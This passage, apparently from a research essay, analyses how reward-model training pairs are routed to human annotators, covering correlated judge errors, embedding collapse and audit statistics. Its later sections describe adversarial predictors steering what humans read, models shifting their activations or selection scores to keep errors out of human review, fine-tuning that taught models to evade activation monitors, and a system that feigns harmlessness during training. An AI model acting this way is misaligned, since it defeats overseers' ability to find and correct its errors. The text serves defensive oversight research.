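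But models share many of their mistakes, and this limits what a committee can add. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models used as judges. For n judges with equal correlations ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide the same information is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which gives about 3.5 here. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, since the formula never rises above 1/ρ, or about 4.8.

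The overlap seems to be especially large for confident errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language models 84 items that a specialised judging model had confidently judged wrong. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, when the expected number was about 121. One possible explanation in the paper is that the written criterion clearly pointed to one answer and the human raters had departed from it. In that case the criterion needs revising, and comparing the verdicts of models that all read the same criterion would not reveal the problem.

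Some scores detect wrong verdicts better than a plain count of votes. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) looked only at items where at least 80% of the judges agreed, and its risk score, SCUR, separated wrong verdicts from right ones better than the alternatives on all five benchmarks. This is a reason to improve the ranking, but it doesn't show how many errors remain below the cut-off.

### Embeddings that merge different answers

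Distance-based scores fail when the embedding leaves out the difference that matters. In feature collapse, inputs that should be far apart get nearly the same embedding. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) explains that distance-based methods need extra constraints during training to prevent this. It also cites experiments in which the density of embeddings around an input was not enough to indicate whether the prediction was correct.

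*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that only a few dimensions of an embedding help to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, and that the best dimensions depend on the unfamiliar inputs. A developer who has never seen those inputs therefore can't know which dimensions to use to detect them.

Training a reward model can bring embeddings closer together. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) measured the angle between the embeddings of chosen and rejected responses at the position used to compute the reward. Fine-tuning reduced this angle from 27.6° to about 4°, whether the training data was harmful or merely taught politeness. If the embeddings have equal length, the distance between the two responses falls to about a seventh of its original value.

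This doesn't necessarily ruin selection. If every z shrinks by the same factor and the developer recomputes H, leverage stays the same. The angle can also fall because all the embeddings have gained a large shared component, which cancels out in z. Problems can arise if the developer combines new embeddings with an old H, or keeps a fixed rule such as "treat anything closer than this distance as a duplicate". After fine-tuning, that rule could discard pairs with important differences.

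Negation is the standard example of embeddings that are too similar. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have very similar embeddings. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) found that much of this apparent insensitivity to negation comes from shared words, since a reversal usually changes one word while a faithful restatement replaces most of them. In all 180 cases of an ordinary comparison, reversing a sentence changed its embedding less than restating it did. When the comparison controlled for shared words, the reversal changed the embedding more in 29 of 36 cases.

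So the embedding may well contain the reversal, but raw distance mostly reflects wording. Distance therefore helps little with the heater manual, where the two summaries share nearly every word. A classifier trained to detect changed numbers and missing negations might find the difference in the embedding. A simpler option is an ordinary text comparison, which could flag all pairs of responses that are nearly identical except for a number or a "not". The router could then send those pairs to a person whatever their score.

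A richer embedding helps only up to a point. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) splits a reward model's excess loss into the information lost when the embedding merges responses that people distinguish and the conflict that remains when a single reward has to fit many people's preferences. Separating more responses reduces the lost information, but it also gives the reward more comparisons to fit, and people's combined preferences may not form one consistent ranking. The paper proves, under a mild assumption, that the lower bounds on the two losses move in opposite directions.

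### A budget spent on noise

A router can also send annotators examples that the reward model learns nothing from. Suppose the pool contains 2,000 garbled pairs on which the reward model predicts a tie. If the developer ranks pairs by the entropy of the prediction, these pairs can fill four batches of 500. The annotators have to guess, so their labels average out to a tie, and the remaining garbled pairs keep their high entropy scores.

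Margatina and Aletras describe an older experiment on sentence pairs in which uncertainty-based selection did badly for this reason. When the researchers removed the hard-to-learn examples from the pool, uncertainty-based selection beat random selection. But the experiment was a simulation, so the researchers already had every label. A developer has to recognise a useless example before paying for its label, or soon afterwards.

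An annotator can easily remove useless examples with a "discard" button. The developer can also stop drawing from a cluster once about twenty labels have not improved predictions on it. Automatic filters that remove isolated examples before anyone reads them are riskier, because a question in a rare dialect may be just as isolated as a string of random characters.

Filtering the pool can also remove much of the reason for active learning. Hakimi and colleagues first used a language model to keep only comments about immigration, then compared four selection rules with random choice. None of the rules was reliably better. Ranking by entropy was slightly ahead most often. With human labels, its average score over the rounds was 0.658, compared with 0.647 for random choice. The two rules that spread labels across embeddings did worse, probably because the filtered comments were so similar.

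### Labels that outlive the model

People often keep using a preference dataset after they stop using the model that selected its examples. Burr Settles warned in a 2009 survey, quoted by Margatina and Aletras, that an actively chosen training set is "inherently tied to the model that was used to generate it", and later experiments supported this.

Even two versions of the same language model can need different data. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B on two separate collections of text and then trained both versions with DPO on each of three preference datasets. The dataset that gave one version its highest win rate gave the other its lowest. Lin and colleagues take this as a reason to let the model in training choose its own data, but it also suggests that data chosen by one model may not suit the next. Their datasets were clusters of similar texts, however, so the experiment doesn't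 directly compare selected data with random data for a successor.

A dataset may be used for a different purpose as well as with a different model. The DeltaQwen dataset in *ActiveUltraFeedback* was excellent for fine-tuning but produced poor reward models. The paper attributes the poor reward models to all the responses coming from the same two models.

Choosing a share of every batch at random gives some protection, because that choice doesn't depend on any model. How large the share should be depends on how long the labels will be used. A developer who has to collect new answers for each model family anyway, as Lambert advises, is harmed less by selection errors than one who plans to reuse the dataset for years.

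### Blind spots that survive retraining

Retraining on new labels can correct a confident error if the labels happen to cover similar examples. Otherwise the error can persist through every round. Suppose the reward model is confidently wrong about all 1,000 pairs on some topic. A random sample of 5,000 pairs would include about 50 of them. Selection by small margins may include none, which leaves the model without labels from that topic to correct its predictions. If the automatic labeller makes the same mistake, 1,000 wrong labels also enter the training data, the margins grow, and the pairs rank even lower in the next round.

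None of the studies here follows one blind spot through several rounds of selection, but some show errors stable enough that they could persist that long. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues compared the confident errors that Llama 3.1 8B made under two framings of the same trivia questions. The two sets overlapped by 27%, compared with less than 4% for random sets of errors of the same size.

Hakimi and colleagues found a few comments that nearly every retrained classifier got wrong. One was a sarcastic remark that used *Leitkultur*, a German term for a dominant national culture that immigrants should adopt. The sarcasm could be aimed at that idea or at tolerance. Classifiers trained on human labels, GPT-5.2 labels and Qwen3.5 labels all chose the same wrong reading, with confidence of 0.88, 0.94 and 0.92 respectively. People could reasonably hesitate over the remark, as they did over half the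 pictures on which a committee of image classifiers agreed. But the classifiers' confidence would have kept the remark out of the queue for human judgment.

A stopping rule can also hide errors. Pascual and colleagues stopped collecting labels when their three models no longer disagreed about new requests. This agreement could mean that the models were all correct or that they all made the same mistakes.

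Choosing some pairs at random breaks the loop and takes only a small share of the labels. If the developer fills 50 of the 500 places in each batch at random, nine rounds include 450 random pairs, and the chance that none of them comes from the 1,000-pair topic is about 1%. A few labels may not be enough to correct the model's error on that topic, but a person who sees four or five similar mistakes can search for more.

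### Annotators who see only hard cases

Annotators who see only the router's selections may lose the sense of a normal answer that they would get from reading ordinary pairs. After two hundred borderline medical answers, an annotator might think a mildly careless one looks fine by comparison, or might start to see every answer as dangerous. Either would shift the labels without any change in the guidelines.

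This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it in language-model annotation. Hakimi and colleagues note that live annotators may recalibrate from round to round. Their experiment could not show this because it used labels collected beforehand. They also note that sustained exposure to hostile content has documented psychological risks. A queue that concentrates the worst examples would increase that exposure.

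There is better evidence that a model's suggestions influence annotators. *Double Triangle Annotation* cites a study in which people who saw a model's label became more confident but no faster, and tended to defer to the model. A reviewer who defers to a confidently wrong model won't correct its error, even when the example reaches the queue. *Double Triangle Annotation* therefore presents two conflicting answers instead of one suggestion. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from what they say, annotators saw the model's answer only after giving their own.

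That project also shows why a developer should keep using disagreement queues. For most labels, human annotators doing routine work were right more than 90% of the time when they applied the label, but they often missed about half of the cases where a label belonged. The model caught some of those omissions, and an expert then reviewed the examples on which the annotators and the model disagreed.

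The simplest precaution is to mix ordinary pairs into the queue without marking them. Ten random pairs in every fifty would give annotators something to compare the hard ones with. Repeating a few pairs with settled answers would also show whether the annotators' standards had drifted.

### What a selected sample misstates

Human labels on the selected pairs can all be correct and still misrepresent the pool. Suppose the automatic labeller is wrong on 30% of the 5,000 pairs that people read and on 2% of the other 95,000. It makes 1,500 + 1,900 = 3,400 errors, an error rate of 3.4%. A developer who looked only at the human-labelled pairs would estimate the rate at 30%.

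Estimates of average preferences go wrong in the same way. Suppose the longer response wins 70% of the pairs not sent to humans but only half of the near-ties that were sent, so that it wins 69% of the whole pool. Judging from the human labels alone, people would seem not to care about length.

Selecting near-ties needn't distort θ. If the Bradley–Terry formula is exactly right for the embedding, the probability of each answer depends only on z, regardless of how the pair was chosen. But if the formula is only an approximation, the best θ depends on the mix of pairs, and a sample full of near-ties may produce weights that fit the rest of the pool badly.

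Inverse-probability weighting can correct the averages. Let πᵢ be the probability that the router sends pair i to a person, and let eᵢ be 1 if the automatic label is wrong and 0 if it is right. For a pool of N pairs, the estimated error rate is

(1/N) Σ eᵢ/πᵢ,

where the sum covers only the selected pairs. A pair with a selection probability of 1/90 enters the sample one time in 90 and counts 90 times when it does, so on average it counts once.

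Suppose the router samples 4,000 of the 10,000 highest-scoring pairs and 1,000 of the other 90,000. The weights are 2.5 and 90. If people find 1,200 errors in the high-scoring sample and 20 in the other, the estimated total is

1,200 × 2.5 + 20 × 90 = 4,800,

or 4.8% of the pool. The unweighted rate is 24.4%. The weighted estimate has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, nearly all of it from the 20 errors with large weights. Smaller selection probabilities would make it noisier still.

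The method fails completely when the router takes the 5,000 highest scores. Every selected pair then has π = 1 and every other pair has π = 0, and no weight can represent a pair that had no chance of selection. In the earlier example, the formula would return 1,500/100,000, or 1.5%, because it would count no errors among the 95,000 unsent pairs. A better statistical method can't fix this, because the developer would see the same human labels even if all 95,000 were wrong.

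The solution is to give every pair some chance of selection and to record that chance when the router draws the pair, because a developer who retrains the model can't easily reconstruct it later.

Choosing pairs based on earlier answers can also make ordinary confidence intervals misleading. Suppose people are evenly divided over a pair, and the developer calculates an ordinary 95% interval after each of ten equal batches of votes, stopping as soon as the interval excludes a tie. The developer will declare a false winner about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

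Zhao and Jun note that their own confidence bound doesn't hold for adaptively collected data either. Their round-based algorithm collects fresh labels so that the bound holds, which doubles the number of labels for its main rounds.

### Auditing the other 95,000

Suppose people check an audit sample of 300 automatic labels, drawn at random from the 95,000, and find no errors. If the true error rate were e, the chance of that result would be

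(1 − e)³⁰⁰.

This equals 5% when e is about 1%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, which still allows about 950 errors. After n checks that find no errors, the bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 such checks.

| Checks, all clean | Upper bound on error rate | Errors still possible in 95,000 | Cost at $10 a check |
|---|---|---|---|
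| 24 | 11.7% | 11,100 | $240 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 2,800 | $1,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 950 | $3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95 | $30,000 |

Published audits are often small. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), a study of clinical-trial documents, experts reviewed the 40 items on which a language model was least confident and confirmed 35. They also checked 24 random items from the rest and confirmed them all. The researchers concluded that the method was about as accurate as having two people label everything independently. But finding no errors in 24 items is compatible with an error rate of 11%, close to the 12.5% found among the low-confidence items.

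*LLM_annotate* (2026), a software package for annotating fictional characters, has users review 100 random annotations by default. In its example, the reviewer judged 1% to be incorrect, with an interval from 0% to 5%. The review covered only annotations the software had made, so this error rate excludes any it missed.

Even at a low error rate, many relevant examples can also be lost when the discarded set is large. Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check 500 of the roughly 252,000 comments that their topic filter had removed, and it found none about immigration. If those 500 were a simple random sample, up to about 1,500 of the removed comments could still be relevant. GPT-5.2 had marked 5,651 of the retained comments as hostile, so missing another 1,500 hostile comments would matter. The researchers acknowledge that human review would be stronger evidence.

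All these bounds assume that checkers recognise every error they see. If hurried annotators notice the missing zero in the heater summary only 30% of the time, and other errors are equally hard to spot, 300 checks that find no errors bound the error rate at 3.3% rather than 1%, so more than 3,100 errors could remain.

Auditors also mark correct labels as wrong when the question is subjective. An expert who relabelled 120 of the TikTok comments agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them. At that level of disagreement, an auditor checking 300 labels would almost always flag at least one, even if every label matched the majority view. Unless the developer decides beforehand what counts as an error and excludes pairs where reasonable people differ, the audit will mostly measure disagreement.

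Even when an audit finds errors, its estimate of the error rate can be imprecise. Ten errors in 500 checks give an estimated rate of 2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 3.6%, or from 900 to 3,500 wrong labels. Ten examples are also too few to train a detector like the one in *HACK*, though a person reading them may notice a pattern, such as six of the ten involving tidy prose about medicine.

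### What remains of the saving

Having people label all 100,000 pairs would cost $1 million, while labeling 5,000 selected pairs would cost $80,000 even with the larger audit. If the budget is fixed at 5,000 judgments, however, the audit's 3,000 checks leave only 2,000 for everything else.

Random selection is the harder baseline to beat. Suppose a reward model trained on 5,000 labelled examples chosen by a good selection score is as accurate as one trained on 8,000 chosen at random. The 3,000 labels saved would be just enough for the larger audit. Random selection needs no separate audit of the automatic labeller, because the randomly chosen examples already represent the whole pool. If the labeller's error rate is 2%, 8,000 random labels measure that rate to within about 0.3 percentage points.

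The selection rule may also save nothing, as Oh and colleagues found for online DPO. A developer would then be paying for an audit to make up for a rule that had gained nothing.

Each audit covers only one labeller and one set of unsent pairs, so retraining increases the number of human judgments needed. If both change in each of nine rounds, auditing every round with 300 checks takes 2,700 judgments. It takes fewer judgments to include a few random pairs in each batch as an early warning and run one full audit at the end, before the automatic labels go into training.

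That audit should be stricter when the errors could do more harm. If 950 wrong labels are scattered over topics like poems and holiday plans, they add only a little noise, and 300 checks are enough. But if they all favour confident prose about drug doses, they could teach the model something dangerous, and a general audit would probably miss the pattern. If 1,000 of the unsent pairs concern drug doses, a random sample of 300 from all 95,000 will include about three of them.

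The developer should therefore audit such topics separately. Checking a random 300 of the 1,000 drug-dose pairs costs the same $3,000. If a pharmacist who can recognise the mistakes finds none in that sample, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than eight remain among the 1,000 pairs.

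## When the selecting model cannot be trusted

Shortcuts and gaps in the training data leave errors that a router happens to miss. In the worst case, the errors are in the examples the router is least likely to send to a human, as if an adversary had put them there. A method that handles this case also handles every milder one. There is also a practical reason to consider the worst case. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that frontier models behave differently when they believe nobody is observing them.

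### One human answer for 100,000 predictions

Christiano posed the worst case as an open problem in Arbital's *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*. Every day, a system answers 100,000 questions by predicting what a person would say, and a person has time to answer one of them. A day is bad if even one prediction is unacceptable. The problem is to choose the daily question in a way that minimizes the number of bad days, even if the errors are adversarial.

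Christiano measures errors by log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to the person's actual answer. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 2 bits. On a bad day, the predictor's expected loss over all 100,000 questions is at least 1 bit higher than that of a good enough predictor. But the predictor learns fast, so its total loss over all the questions people ever answer is at most 10 bits higher than the good enough predictor's.

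If the daily question is random, a bad day reveals an average excess of at least 1/100,000 of a bit. The excesses can total only 10 bits, so there can be up to about 1,000,000 bad days, or more than 2,700 years. With 5,000 random answers a day, the limit would fall to about 200 bad days.

A developer who can list the competing hypotheses about how people answer needs far fewer human answers. Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses, one is right, and each gives a definite answer to every question. If the person always answers the question on which the remaining hypotheses disagree most, each answer eliminates at least one wrong hypothesis. After at most 999 answers, the remaining hypotheses agree on every question, and one of them is right. The figure of about 1,000 bad days comes from this reasoning, since a 10-bit disadvantage means the right hypothesis starts with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰,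 or 1,024. Christiano doubts that any method can do better in the worst case, where each wrong hypothesis is wrong about a single question that all the others get right, so each answer eliminates only one.

No known method achieves this for a predictor that has no explicit list of hypotheses, such as a neural network. Christiano considered having the predictor find questions it would answer badly, but a large loss doesn't mean the predictor could have done better. If people are evenly divided between two answers, even a perfect predictor loses 1 bit. Only the reducible part of the loss matters, and Christiano found no way to estimate it from the predictor that works in the worst case.

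### What the proofs require

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves guarantees for a learner that does have a list. The learner imitates a person, and at each step it considers the most probable hypotheses about what that person would do. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it, and the remaining probability is the chance that it asks the person. If one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the minimums are 0.6 and 0.1, so the learner asks with probability 0.3.

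In a simulated travel agency, a learner with about half a million hypotheses asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left. The theorem does not guarantee so few requests. With the simulation's settings, it limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but that sum could never exceed 32,768 because each step adds at most 1. The theorem also requires the true hypothesis to be among the learner's hypotheses, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic.

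The discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post announcing the paper, explains why the limit is so high. If the true hypothesis starts with probability δ, the worst case can take about 1/δ questions. One reply sketches an improvement for yes-or-no answers. If the harmful hypotheses have a total probability of at most ε, the learner can safely give any answer that leads by more than ε, because the harmful ones can't have produced that lead. The number of questions is then roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. If ε is 1% and δ is 0.01%, ε/δ is 100, whereas 1/δ is 10,000. But nobody knows the real value of ε/δ, and one participant thought it could easily be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Another objection is that efficient algorithms probably run one hypothesis most of the time, so there may be no other hypotheses to compare it with.

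An agent can use distances between embeddings to decide when to ask for help, without needing a probability for every hypothesis. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent whose mistakes can be irreparable. They prove that if the agent asks a mentor about only a vanishing share of inputs, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. It can avoid this if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a learnable class and if, in some embedding, an action that is safe for one input is about as safe for nearby inputs. Their algorithm asks about some inputs at random. It also asks when an input is far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take.

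The heater manual shows how the assumption about neighbours can fail, since the two summaries are almost identical and only one is safe. The number of dimensions is also a problem. For T inputs and an embedding of n numbers, the limit on questions grows as

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

Ignoring constants, the agent would ask at most about 32,000 questions for 100,000 inputs when n = 2, but about 99,930 when n = 4,096. With a language model's embedding, the proof therefore allows the agent to ask about nearly every input. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves guarantees for a different agent, which hands control to a trusted mentor when it is uncertain, but leaves computable versions to future work.

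### A predictor that disagrees on purpose

Jessica Taylor raised a different objection to asking where predictors disagree most. In *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, one predictor is good, the others may be arbitrarily bad, and nobody knows which is which. If software searches all possible questions for the greatest disagreement, a bad predictor can control what the person reads by disagreeing strongly on a particular question. For example, that question could contain text that manipulates the reader, so merely asking it would cause harm.

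Taylor's remedy is to use only questions that arise naturally. The system takes them one at a time and compares predictions from the predictors that have scored well so far. If they agree, the system uses their prediction. If they disagree significantly, a person answers, and the system uses that answer and updates every predictor's score. A bad predictor can still behave well until a question that suits it arrives, but it can't create that question. Ordinary questions are also unlikely to harm the people who read them.

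Disagreements may come up when nobody has time to answer, so the software could search for questions that are likely to arise and ask them early. Taylor recommends keeping this search weak by having it consider few possibilities and never look at the predictors' internals. The question it finds then contains little information about those internals, so a bad predictor has little chance to design it.

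Arbital's *Reliable prediction* calls this approach "knows what it knows" learning and notes that guarantees are hard to prove for anything beyond a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors. A linear reward layer on a frozen embedding is close to the linear case. But the guarantee would still require that some linear function of the embedding predict people's answers well, and there may be no such function if the embedding comes from an untrusted model.

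### Can a model manage its own representations?

Routing by embeddings does what Taylor advises against, because it searches a model's internals to decide what people read. The risk depends on who wrote the text. If people wrote all 100,000 pairs, choosing one conveys less than 17 bits, about as much as three or four random letters, which is too little to compose a manipulative message. But developers often want responses from the model in training, and that model then influences both the text and its selection.

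For training data, the greater danger is probably that ambiguous examples never enter the queue for human judgment. In Taylor's scheme, disagreement with the good predictor exposes a bad one. A developer who relies on a single model has no such check. If that model gives the painkiller pair a large margin and an embedding close to many labelled pairs, the pair counts as clear by both margin and distance.

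Embeddings may still be harder for a model to control than its stated confidence. A model can write "95% sure" after any answer, and training directly shapes what it writes. But it could change its embedding of a text somebody else wrote only by changing how it processes that text.

Researchers disagree about whether models can control their own activations, the internal numbers from which embeddings come. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) reported that models can control some of them. In one task, models saw sentences with labels computed from their activations and had to write a new sentence that matched a given label. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, objected that a model could succeed just by writing, say, an obviously kind sentence. They had four models repeat a fixed sentence and showed them only a score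 after each turn. Some effects were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent across models and datasets.

Baldelli and colleagues then tested ten open models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. They scaled the scores so that the 1st and 99th percentiles of ordinary sentences were 100 points apart. When models wrote their own sentences, one moved its score by 24 points, but sentences written by a different model of similar skill could move that score about as far. When the sentence was fixed, seven models showed no control over their scores. For the other three, the score differed by at most about 2 points between trying to raise it and trying to lower it. In a further test on eight models, none learned to lower a safety monitor's score on text that the monitor should flag, though one could raise it.

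These results support the counter-argument more strongly for text the model didn't write than for its own responses, where it can change the embedding by changing the words. The models are also small by current standards. Baldelli and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning taught models to evade activation monitors, which is a concern here because the selecting model may itself be in training. None of these experiments tested selection scores or compared embeddings with stated confidence.

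Even a small shift could matter if the router uses a strict cut-off. Suppose selection scores follow a bell curve on the same 100-point scale, and people read the top 5,000 of 100,000 pairs. About 900 of those 5,000 would be within 2 points of the cut-off, so a model that could lower the scores of pairs it chose by 2 points could remove any of these 900 from the queue, but none of the other 4,100.

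### Outsiders who plant examples

Outsiders who write prompts or contribute to public datasets can plant examples designed to attract or avoid human labeling. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, trained a classifier to tell handwritten fives from sixes while a simulated attacker kept adding confusing images to the pool, hoping they would be selected. Uncertainty sampling, which was the best selection rule without the attack, chose the attacker's image every time and became the worst, even though the labels were consistent. Random selection did well under attack but poorly without one.

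The remedy was to choose some images by uncertainty sampling and the rest by how much they were expected to improve the classifier. This mixture resisted the attack and had little downside when there was no attack. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, likewise found that planted images did more damage to image classifiers that selected by uncertainty than to those that selected at random.

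An outsider who wants planted examples to avoid human judgment will instead try to make them look clear. Mixing two selection rules may not prevent this if both rely on the model's predictions, so part of the selection has to be random.

Miller and colleagues argue that attackers rarely know a classifier as well as such experiments assume. But if a developer computes embeddings with a public model, as Zhao and Jun did with Gemma 2, outsiders can compute the same embeddings. Developers can avoid this by using a private model to select examples.

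### An independent selector and random checks

Here, a selector is independent if the model in training can't change the selector's score for a given text. A separate model frozen before training begins is independent in this sense, so the trained model can't hide a pair from it by changing its own embeddings. The selector may still miss errors, because different models share many mistakes, and an earlier copy of the same model may have the same fault from the start. If the trained model writes the responses, it can also learn wording that the selector scores as clear.

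Random checks offer a stronger guarantee because no model influences which pairs people see. The audit calculation requires a random sample and checkers who recognise errors, but it doesn't depend on where the errors are. Its limit on the error rate therefore holds even if an adversary chose the location of every error, as long as the developer finalises the responses and automatic labels before drawing the sample.

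The audit bounds the number of errors, but not the harm they do. Suppose an adversary puts ten wrong labels where they do the most harm. If the developer checks 300 of the 95,000 unsent pairs, the chance of finding at least one of the ten is about 3%. With 3,000 checks, it is about 27%.

Whether that is good enough depends on the stakes. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano considers situations where no small number of decisions matters much. What matters then is average behaviour, and a developer with a good training objective can keep retraining on new data and correct mistakes before they add up to serious harm. Most wrong labels on poems about goldfish are low-stakes in this sense. Some of the finished model's decisions may not be, and an audit of its training labels doesn't test those decisions. Testing the model directly has limits too. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail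 Risk in Neural Networks* describes a system that pretends to be harmless during training so that it can do harm later, and warns that a sufficiently advanced one might keep pretending even through extensive adversarial training.
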